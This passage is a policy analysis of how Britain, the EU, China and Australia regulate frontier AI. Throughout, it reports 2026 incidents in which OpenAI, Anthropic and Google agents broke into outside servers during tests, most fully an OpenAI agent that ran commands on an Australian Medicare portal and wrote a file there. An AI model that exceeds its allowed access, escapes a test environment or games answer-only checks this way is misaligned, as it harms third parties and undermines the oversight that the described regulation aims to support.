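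Three weeks later, Narayan set out the government's case in a session transcribed in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He argued that AI is a general-purpose method, like statistics, and that the law on discrimination, privacy or safety applies whatever method is used. He also argued that particular harms are easier to regulate than a technology. Regulators therefore enforce the law after a product is released, and the institute provides early information about what the models can do.

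He gave an example of how this should work. The Online Safety Act covers search engines, pornography sites and services where users talk to each other, so some chatbots fell outside it. When ministers noticed, they asked Parliament for powers to extend the Act to those chatbots.

Baroness Chakrabarti, a human rights lawyer on the committee, objected that medicines need approval before anyone can sell them. Narayan answered that AI is much more like the internet. When she asked which regulators could block a dangerous system in advance, he named only the rules on automated decisions about individuals.

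Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked about the analysis of gaps in AI regulation that her committee's predecessor had called for in 2023. Narayan replied that he had "not seen a single look that says, 'Where are the gaps on AI?'" He pointed to the chatbot change and to routine reviews within each sector, but could not say whether regulators outside his own department had checked for gaps. More than two years after Bletchley, the government knew a great deal about the models but had no overall picture of its own laws. Such an analysis costs little and needs no cooperation from developers, so its absence is hard to excuse.

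Others have defended relying on existing regulators. Lord Harper, a Conservative peer, told the Lords in June 2026 that those regulators should apply a set of principles and balance them against their duties to promote growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that a single body might lack the specialist knowledge to judge AI in both hospitals and law firms. They add that approving a finished product is difficult because developers keep updating their models.

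These are good arguments about the uses of AI. A medical regulator is better placed than a new AI office to judge software that reads X-rays. The arguments are much weaker for frontier models, because the most serious dangers are not confined to one sector. If a British laboratory's agents broke into another company's servers during a test, as OpenAI's did in July, it is unclear which of the 13 regulators would be in charge. The ICO could act if personal data leaked. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes hacking a crime, but only if a person intends to gain access, and in such a case there might be no such person.

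### The September report and the missing reply

The Joint Committee published its conclusions on 14 September 2026. It called for an AI bill that would sort systems by risk and place duties on everyone in the supply chain, from the designer to the business that uses the finished product. Companies would need advance approval for high-risk systems. A single independent body, set up by statute, would write codes of practice, monitor harms and punish offenders. The committee would also ban some uses, such as subliminal techniques, and the development of very powerful systems such as artificial superintelligence. It wants a public consultation on the details.

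Most of the report concerns discrimination, privacy and the right to challenge a decision, but it also covers loss of control. It cites OpenAI's July incident as evidence that AI systems can ignore or override instructions, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*.

Their bill would be far larger than the one Labour promised. A law for a handful of frontier developers could be short, but a law for every employer that uses AI to sift job applications would take years and face much more opposition. If ministers combine the two, arguments over hiring software could delay the rules on dangerous models.

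The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, has introduced a narrower bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. It would prohibit superintelligent AI, defined as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or circumvent the human authorities. Nobody could be sure that a model met this definition until it was built, so the bill relies on monitoring and restricting "precursors", the inputs that could help to create one. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November. Few bills from individual MPs become law, and this one had no government backing.

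The government first responded to the committee by praising the institute, which a spokesperson described as the best-resourced in the world, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*. A full reply was due by 14 November. Privacy International complains in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed "with no commitments", and it has joined other organisations in writing to the prime minister about it.

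### Cyber defence in place of a frontier law

Ministers have been much more active on cybersecurity. In a speech on 12 October, Narayan said that the government's monitoring service had cut the time needed to fix known weaknesses in its systems from 50 days to eight. He said two pilot schemes using frontier AI had helped find and repair more than a thousand vulnerabilities. He promised to look at amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the Lords, so that serious AI incidents and near misses would be reported. He told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not control.

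That last request had no law behind it. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in the announcement, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She added that incident reporting might apply only to victims, such as a water company, and not to the developer whose model attacked it.

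On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons committees, that the world was approaching a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction. No British prime minister before him had gone so far in describing the danger. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his plans. He will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Budget has added £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will require essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

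This spending deserves credit, because better defences for hospitals are the kind of ordinary, affordable measure that the European Court of Human Rights would look for if a British family brought a claim there. Oddly, though, the bill does not cover government services such as the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. Burnham was speaking after a cyberattack on that department, and he said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. An amendment will commit ministers only to review whether the bill should cover such services.

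The plans also contain no frontier AI bill. Burnham wants other governments to agree that developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and that independent experts should be able to check their work. Parliament could already require all of this from Google DeepMind. Burnham may think a British law passed now would limit his options in the G20 negotiations, or drive developers away before other countries had matched it. Those would be respectable reasons to wait, but he has asked the companies to be transparent without explaining why he does not require it.

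This makes Britain's conduct harder to classify than Washington's. The Trump administration considered binding rules and publicly rejected them, while Labour promised them and then let the dates pass. Narayan said in August that ministers would consider regulation if the voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public. The condition was sensible, but he did not say how anyone would know when it had been met. The summer's breaches and the interruption of the institute's access both seem like occasions to explain that.

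### Hermer's article and the Covid precedent

Richard Hermer, who had been attorney general (the government's chief legal adviser) for two years, published an article in October 2026 that the Argentine website Formosa Deportiva reposted. He called AI an "existential risk to humanity" and wrote that the time to address it was limited. He thought it ludicrous to let the industry regulate itself, since companies and investors gain from releasing new models as fast as they can. He pointed out that no manufacturer could sell a toaster with a 10% chance of electrocuting its owner. He wanted governments to slow frontier AI until they were clear they could manage the risks.

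The toaster comparison is imperfect because engineers can test thousands of toasters and count the failures, while a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI is somebody's judgement, and Hermer admits that nobody knows the real figure. But he is right about who must make sure a product is safe. British law requires a toaster's manufacturer to do this before selling it, but places no similar duty on the developer of a frontier model.

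Hermer praised the leadership of Sunak, Starmer and Burnham without criticising his former colleagues, and argued that international law would matter most because the problem is too large for one country. He did not mention the bill that the government promised while he was its lawyer. His argument is a strong reply to ministers who would rely on voluntary agreements, but it also gives them a reason to put off a British law until there is a treaty.

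Britain has recent experience of a government that did not prepare for a threat it knew about. In July 2024 Baroness Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published her first report, on the country's preparations before 2020. She found that the government had planned for the wrong pandemic. Its only strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza, and ministers had never updated it. Officials had run exercises that exposed weaknesses, including one in 2016 based on a coronavirus, but did not act on many of the lessons. Hallett concluded that the system had failed the citizens of all four nations of the United Kingdom.

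Her findings are uncomfortable for the present government, even though she had the advantage of hindsight and no AI system has done anything comparable to Covid. The AI Security Institute does for AI roughly what those exercises did for pandemics, and no law obliges the ministers who receive its results to act on them either. Like the influenza plan, the defences that ministers are now building are meant for a danger they have already seen. Better-protected computers will help if the next emergency is a cyberattack, but much less if it is the one that Burnham described to the Liaison Committee.

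## The European Union and China, which passed binding rules

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to demand access to a frontier model, order its developer to reduce the risks and, as a last resort, take the model off the European market. Britain's AI Security Institute has none of these powers. China has required public chatbots to pass an official check since 2023. The EU and China have both passed binding rules, which the United States declined to do and Britain has put off. Critics ask whether the rules cover the most serious dangers and whether officials enforce them.

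### How the AI Act protects people

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and its bans took effect first, in February 2025. Nobody may sell or use AI in the EU that manipulates people in ways likely to cause them significant harm, exploits their age or disability, gives them social scores that lead to unfair treatment, or predicts crimes from personality alone. Police may use live facial recognition in public only in narrow cases, such as the search for an abducted child. The maximum fine for breaking a ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

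The Act sets stricter duties for uses that it classes as high-risk. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among them. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, must look for bias in its training data, keep technical records and design the product so that a person can oversee and overrule it. It must also report serious incidents to the authorities. These duties do not yet apply, because the EU postponed them in July 2026.

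The Act's most important rules for frontier AI cover general-purpose models. Every developer of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Californian and New York laws. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is not dangerous despite its size. The Commission can also add a smaller model to the group.

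Developers of systemic-risk models have four extra duties, which Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes:

1. Evaluate the model, including through adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave.
2. Assess and reduce its systemic risks.
3. Document serious incidents and report them to the authorities.
4. Protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattacks.

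Developers who publish a model under an open licence still have these duties. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control among the systemic risks. EU law therefore requires developers to assess the danger that Trump has called a hoax.

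Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice that independent experts wrote in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral have signed it, but Meta refused. The code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. A breach like the one at Hugging Face could therefore be reportable in the EU, though it probably would not be in California.

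The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request documents, run its own tests and order corrective measures. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine for a model developer as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine. Developers of models that went on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

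### Why the EU delayed the high-risk rules

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the final version took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

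*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the official reasons. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply, the national authorities that would enforce the rules, and the bodies that would check the products were all late. Without them, compliance would have cost much more than lawmakers expected. The European Commission also presented its original proposal as part of a wider effort to make Europe more competitive by reducing the burden of regulation.

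The practical reason is a good one, because a company can't easily prove that its software meets an unwritten standard, and nobody can check compliance without inspectors. However, European institutions and national governments caused much of the delay themselves. In the Italian waste case, the European Court of Human Rights refused to let a state use its own failure to investigate as a defence, and someone rejected by a biased hiring system in 2027 could make a similar complaint about late standards. Discrimination and data protection law would still protect that person, because the Omnibus did not suspend it.

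In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about the delay. More than a hundred civil society groups had criticized the wider package of digital reforms the previous November. The final text addressed some of the objections. The Commission had wanted the new dates to depend on when the standards were ready, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. They also kept a requirement, which the Commission had wanted to remove, that companies register systems they have exempted from the high-risk category.

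A less prominent exemption for models already on sale may matter more than the dates. If a company sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A manufacturer that launches a product in November 2027 could therefore avoid rules that would bind a competitor launching a month later. The exemption spares companies from certifying old products again, but it also gives them a reason to rush new ones out before the deadline.

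The Omnibus also added protection by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers tools intended for this purpose and tools whose developers failed to take reasonable precautions against it. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X, Elon Musk's social network, after sexualised images appeared there through its AI tool Grok. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), it did so under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms. The EU adopted the Omnibus ban quickly by its own standards, and the ban addresses a harm that women and children already suffer.

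The delays did not affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out. The EU postponed the rules on ordinary uses of AI but kept to its timetable for the most dangerous models.

### What the Commission has enforced

When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, the Commission was still days away from gaining the power to issue fines. A group representing small European technology firms complained that Europe's response had been "silence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic revealed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's testing partner had mistakenly left a simulated environment connected to the real internet, and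 the models exploited weak passwords and poorly protected services.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining the power to do so. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. In one, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, independent evaluation and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Some of the recipients were Chinese. A company that gives misleading answers risks a fine, and if the answers are not enough, the Office can evaluate the model itself.

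The Commission took a firmer tone in September. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to get their advanced models under control, and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A week later, Google said that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a test, after guessing passwords for accounts it had treated as part of the test.

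In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but officials found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European organisations and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It received the replies on 24 November (KultureGeek, *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, 2026).

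On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. By early December it had not fined a model developer under the Act or publicly ordered one to change a model.

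### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good legal defence, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market, and the summer's breaches all happened during tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, argue that this exemption leaves Europeans "unprotected". Regnier replied that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market, as The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports.

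Regnier's position is easiest to defend when the model is already on sale. Its developer then has a continuing duty to assess and reduce risks, and a breach during a later test may show that the assessment was poor. Bloomberg's sources describe a similar argument, that the incidents amounted to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The position is harder to defend when nobody outside the company has used the model. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, but they are not law. The Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but it defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an agent that escapes onto the internet by accident doesn't fit that definition well.

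If a company challenged a fine, the EU's courts would have to settle whether the Act covers models before their release. If the company won, the Act would protect Europeans only from models that developers had already released. The members of Parliament would then be right about a serious gap, since the most capable models spend months inside a laboratory before anyone can buy them. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts are also asking how far the Commission's powers extend.

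Victims would have trouble getting compensation too. In 2025 the EU dropped a proposed law that would have made it easier to hold AI companies liable for harm. Its revised rules on defective products, which national governments must adopt by 9 December 2026, will let people claim compensation if defective software injures them or causes them to lose personal property. A company whose servers are broken into by an AI agent cannot claim compensation under these rules.

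### Who can make the Commission act

An ordinary European can complain to the AI Office about an AI system the office supervises, but cannot use its complaint tool to report breaches of the duties on general-purpose models. Businesses that build products on those models can complain about them, and employees can report violations anonymously. A hospital patient worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks has no comparable route, although the rules on cyber offence are partly meant to protect patients.

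The AI Office has about 125 staff. Benifei thinks this is far too few, and Lawfare cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The Omnibus calls on the Commission to give the office adequate staff and money. The EU also needs access to models in order to test them. US export control orders delayed its tests of Anthropic's Mythos model for months and also kept British testers away, and an EU official admitted that such a delay could happen again.

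The same official said the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. If the Commission chose not to enforce the law for fear of the United States, that would be a considered decision, but the public could not judge it unless the Commission admitted it.

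### China's rules for AI services

China regulates AI mainly through shorter measures for particular services, most of them from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. Its measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Companies that offer chatbots or image generators to the public must use lawful training data, protect personal information, take steps against discrimination and stop generating illegal content when they find it. They must also uphold "core socialist values". Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the CAC. By the end of 2024 it had registered 302 generative AI services.

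Since 1 September 2025 China has also required companies to put two labels on AI-generated content, one that users can see or hear and one in the file's metadata that identifies the service that produced it. Social media platforms must check for the metadata label and flag suspected AI-generated posts to users. The EU's transparency rules, in force since August 2026, require labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks in AI-generated content, though companies with older systems had until December to add the marks.

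China's newest rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a human personality and form an emotional relationship with the user. Under the CAC's December 2025 draft, providers would have to watch for signs of dependence, remind users to take a break after two hours and have staff take over a conversation if a user spoke of suicide. Children would need a guardian's consent to use AI companions. The EU has no equivalent rules. It requires companies to tell users when they are talking to a chatbot and bans harmful manipulation, but largely leaves the design of companion services to their makers.

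Chinese regulators enforce their rules faster than European regulators do. During a campaign that began in April 2025, the CAC reported dealing with more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules and removing over 960,000 pieces of content. The measures on generative AI leave most penalties to other laws, and officials can order a company to correct or suspend its service. These orders take effect long before a court could hear an appeal. An unregistered service may also disappear from app stores.

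### Protection and censorship

Many of the same rules control speech. The CAC chooses which services to assess based on their power to influence opinion, which is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. A powerful coding model that a company uses internally needs no assessment, even though a poetry chatbot with millions of users does. Under a 2024 technical document, companies should prepare at least 2,000 test questions and ensure that their models refuse at least 95% of the questions they ought to refuse. Incitement to overthrow the socialist system comes first on the document's list of risks. Chinese chatbots accordingly decline to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

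One way to separate the two purposes is to ask who would object if officials dropped a rule. Parents would miss the limits on AI companions, and people targeted by fraudsters with cloned voices would miss the labels, but nobody outside the government would miss the ban on criticising it. Some rules serve both purposes. The hidden label that helps police find a fraudster can also help them find the author of a satirical video. A duty to protect citizens cannot justify such censorship, because Chinese citizens also need protection from their government. The older tradition that puts a state's restraint first has a strong case here.

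China's system still has features that a safety regulator elsewhere might want. Officials know which AI services are open to the public, can demand tests before release and have shown they will remove a product. If they added cyberattacks and biological weapons to the compulsory tests and published the results, China would regulate released models more strictly than Britain does.

### What Chinese officials say about frontier risks

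Chinese official documents treat extreme AI risks as serious, although most of these documents are not binding. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, warned that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2024 technical document also asked companies to pay attention to models that deceive people or help them write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It set a pass mark for political questions but not for these dangers.

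In February 2025 China's leaders issued a revised national emergency response plan that lists AI security among the risks officials must manage. Two months later Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to strengthen risk assessment and safety supervision for AI. This commitment is close to a statutory duty to protect, but it has no deadline or measure of success. Since November 2025 most network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours. This rule would alert officials to an AI-assisted attack on a hospital, for example.

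These plans suggest that the government expects an AI emergency and wants to manage it, but they reveal less about how it would prevent one. The measures on generative AI exclude models that a company develops without offering them to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a laboratory test that goes wrong or a model released only abroad. Ordinary laws against hacking would still apply. The talks that China and the United States agreed to hold may show how much Chinese officials know about their own developers' models.

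### Which dangers each set of rules covers

| Danger | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes and disguised AI | Labels, plus a ban on sexual deepfakes made without consent | Visible and hidden labels |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | General ban on harmful manipulation | Specific rules since July 2026 |
| Unfair decisions about jobs or credit | High-risk duties from December 2027; data protection and equality law now | Data protection law and rules on recommendation algorithms |
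| Help with cyberattacks and weapons | Binding assessment for the most powerful models | General criminal and cybersecurity law, with AI guidance that is mostly voluntary |
| Loss of control | Binding assessment, but disputed before release | Non-binding guidance and emergency planning |
| Surveillance by the state | Limits on police, with an exemption for national security | Few effective limits |

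The EU's law on frontier risks is better than China's, but China has been more successful at making companies obey its rules. Neither has shown that its officials can stop a dangerous model while it is still in the laboratory. The EU's AI Act also exempts military AI.

An unenforced law can count against a government, as Turkey's gas-extraction rules did at Ümraniye. If a European hospital suffered an attack that a developer's risk assessment should have prevented, the AI Act would similarly show that the danger was foreseeable. The EU has not joined the European Convention on Human Rights, but all 27 of its member states have, so a victim's family could sue a state that had never set up or funded its own regulator.

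Four months is too short a time to call the Commission neglectful. French regulators imposed the first large fine under the EU's data protection law, €50 million on Google, about eight months after that law took effect. The AI Office asked questions within weeks, rejected inadequate answers and followed up. The case for calling the Commission neglectful would be much stronger if the AI Office let the two investigations lapse without giving reasons, or if a year passed and it had not evaluated a single model itself. The delay to the high-risk rules was deliberate, with published reasons and fixed dates, but a second postponement would be harder to excuse.

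It is hard to find out how well China's government protects its citizens from AI risks. Users may report an AI service to the authorities, but no independent court or opposition party can ask the CAC what it knows about the country's most capable models, and a journalist who tried could face punishment. Officials may be testing those models privately for dangerous abilities, which would give citizens more protection than anyone can confirm. If they aren't, citizens may learn of it only after an accident.

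## Australia, where an AI agent entered a government health portal

In June 2026 Australia had no law on frontier AI and no frontier developer of its own. Australians use models built by American companies, and any agent those companies connect to the internet can reach the Australian government's public websites. Early on 19 June (still 18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. The government didn't know until OpenAI emailed it twelve weeks later.

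### What the agent did

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from a statistics agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about four and five in the morning, it moved on to the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs that night and the weeks after it, using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament on 23 November.

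According to OpenAI's email, the agent found that it could use the portal's public reporting page to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. It also saw unpublished aggregate statistics, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The test file is the most worrying detail because an intruder who can write to a server may be able to change what it publishes. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had deleted data or kept access.

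The breach does not appear to have harmed any patients. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it in New York on 24 September, Australian time. He said the portal held only non-sensitive information such as spending figures, according to the transcript, the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). By comparison, a 2022 breach at the insurer Medibank exposed the personal and health claims data of about 9.7 million people, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

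Accounts differ on how many other government sites OpenAI's agents entered. LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* mentions three besides the Medicare portal, while Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* counts at least five in all. The counts may differ partly over whether to include sites that an agent tried but failed to enter. The government has not released the full findings of its review, so outsiders cannot confirm the number.

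It is also unclear whether anyone broke the law. Albanese first said there would "obviously be legal consequences", according to MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI agent 'infiltrated' Australian government website, PM says*. By November, HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* was reporting that the agent had broken no current law, but the federal police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime. Australia's basic offence of unauthorised access applies only to a person who knows the access is unauthorised, and there is no public evidence that anybody at OpenAI told the agent to break in.

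### Ninety-two days

Readers can work out from the tabled documents what took up the time between the breach and the day the prime minister's office heard about it.

| Period in 2026 | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Apparently nobody at OpenAI or Services Australia |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI, which had not told Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | Services Australia, after a delay in reading its email |

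OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs that followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it spent the next month checking the facts. It then emailed a Services Australia mailbox for security tips from the public. Staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours and did not confirm the flaw until 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute only on 19 September.

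Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in early September to discuss working together. Altman did not mention the breach. OpenAI later said that he had not known about it, although others in the company had.

The government told the public five days after the news reached Albanese's office. Meanwhile, officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach first. The delay probably didn't harm patients, but other agencies with similar websites needed to know at once.

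### The rules Australia drafted and dropped

In September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI and general-purpose models, including testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Ministers offered three ways to enact them: amend existing laws one at a time, pass a framework law to amend them together, or write a single AI Act for the whole economy. A Senate committee backed the AI Act that November and wanted it to name large language models as high-risk, according to ArtsHub's *Beacon of hope as Senate releases final report to stop AI theft*. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the guardrails until reviews had identified gaps in existing law.

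The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 omitted the guardrails. Four months later, the Australian Government (2026) replied to the Senate committee that established laws on privacy, consumer protection, online safety and other subjects would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. It gave the new AI Safety Institute A$29.8 million over four years to test frontier models and advise ministers and regulators, but no power to regulate. This inaction was deliberate, as the government had drafted binding rules, taken advice against them and published its reasoning.

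Officials had also warned their own agencies about attacks. Earlier in 2026, the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory* told them that frontier AI creates a "vulnerability storm" by making known weaknesses and old systems more dangerous. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reported that agencies needed to repair long-neglected basics and could protect themselves without the most advanced models. On 11 June, about a week before the breach, the Australian Government's *Securing our future* (2026) cited "rapid jumps in capability" from technologies such as AI.

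### Whether those measures would have exposed the breach

The ten guardrails probably would not have exposed the incident, because none required developers to report incidents to the government, and Australia would have struggled to apply a law about products to an unreleased model in a company's internal test.

The AI Safety Institute could test only the models that developers let it see. With better access, it might have discovered that OpenAI's agents tend to break rules in search of an answer. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argues in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) that testers should examine how an agent completes a task as well as whether it succeeds. An agent that found the right figure for Medicare spending would pass a test that checked only its answer, even if it had hacked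 a server to get it. Such testing would have warned Australia of the general risk, but it would not have revealed the breach itself.

Australia's incident reporting laws failed for a simpler reason. They place the duty to report on the victim of an attack or the holder of the data, and Services Australia did not know it had been attacked. Operators of critical infrastructure must report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours and others within 72. Under the Cyber Security Act of 2024, many businesses must report ransom payments, and privacy law requires organisations to tell people about serious leaks of their personal information. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

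Australia did not require the developer to report the breach. If OpenAI had been obliged to report within 72 hours of finding it, Australia would have learned of it about 26 days sooner. Only closer monitoring, by OpenAI of its agents or by Services Australia of its server, could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach.

### The hearing, the review and the promised law

Parliament had created a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, three weeks before OpenAI's email (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026). Altman declined to appear before the committee about the breach, so Kwon flew to Sydney for the hearing on 6 October and apologised (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). He said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, and had learned that it should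 report even partial information.

Kwon and representatives of Anthropic told the committee they would accept a legal duty to report such breaches. Kwon said the "representatives of society need to make more decisions" so that companies do not make them all. OpenAI had by then notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Anthropic said it had found no incidents involving Australian government systems.

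A separate review by the prime minister's department and security agencies made 18 recommendations, which the government published and accepted in full on 10 November. The recommendation on reporting, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), was only to "consider" a mandatory scheme with deadlines. Ministers went further that day, promising Australian AI Standards that would require frontier companies to report incidents promptly and allow independent evaluation, with a new safety regulator to enforce them, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). The standards are due by the end of 2026 and legislation in 2027. The government has not yet said how quickly a company would have to report.

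The review also proposed that officials consider an offence of "failure to prevent", similar to the one Australia has had for foreign bribery since 2024. A developer could be guilty if its model did harm and the developer had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would not need to prove that anyone at the company knew of a break-in, so the outcome would depend on the company's precautions. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke compared the problem to someone claiming not to have known a gun was loaded.

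The joint committee's final report followed in late November with 46 recommendations. It proposes placing evaluators inside frontier laboratories with "employee-like access" to their systems, and suggests that companies training models abroad could meet this requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. It also recommends barring regulators from using a company's compulsory incident report to penalise it, though they could still penalise it on evidence they gathered themselves. This is a reasonable bargain, because if OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach promptly, Australian investigators could have looked for that evidence in the portal's own logs, which they otherwise had no reason to examine.

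As of early December, none of this had changed the law.

### Developer, home state and affected state

OpenAI bears most of the responsibility. It let an agent without the usual safeguards reach live websites, missed the breach for weeks and then kept it from the victim for about a month. Kwon blamed the delay partly on the novelty of the situation, but that excuse is weak because in July OpenAI had told Hugging Face about suspicious activity within a day of detecting it.

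The United States could have required OpenAI to report, but it has no general rule that makes companies disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. It does control who may use them. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to the joint committee describes how Australian researchers and companies briefly lost access to the most advanced models in June 2026, when American export controls limited those models to US nationals. An American model broke into an Australian server in the same month.

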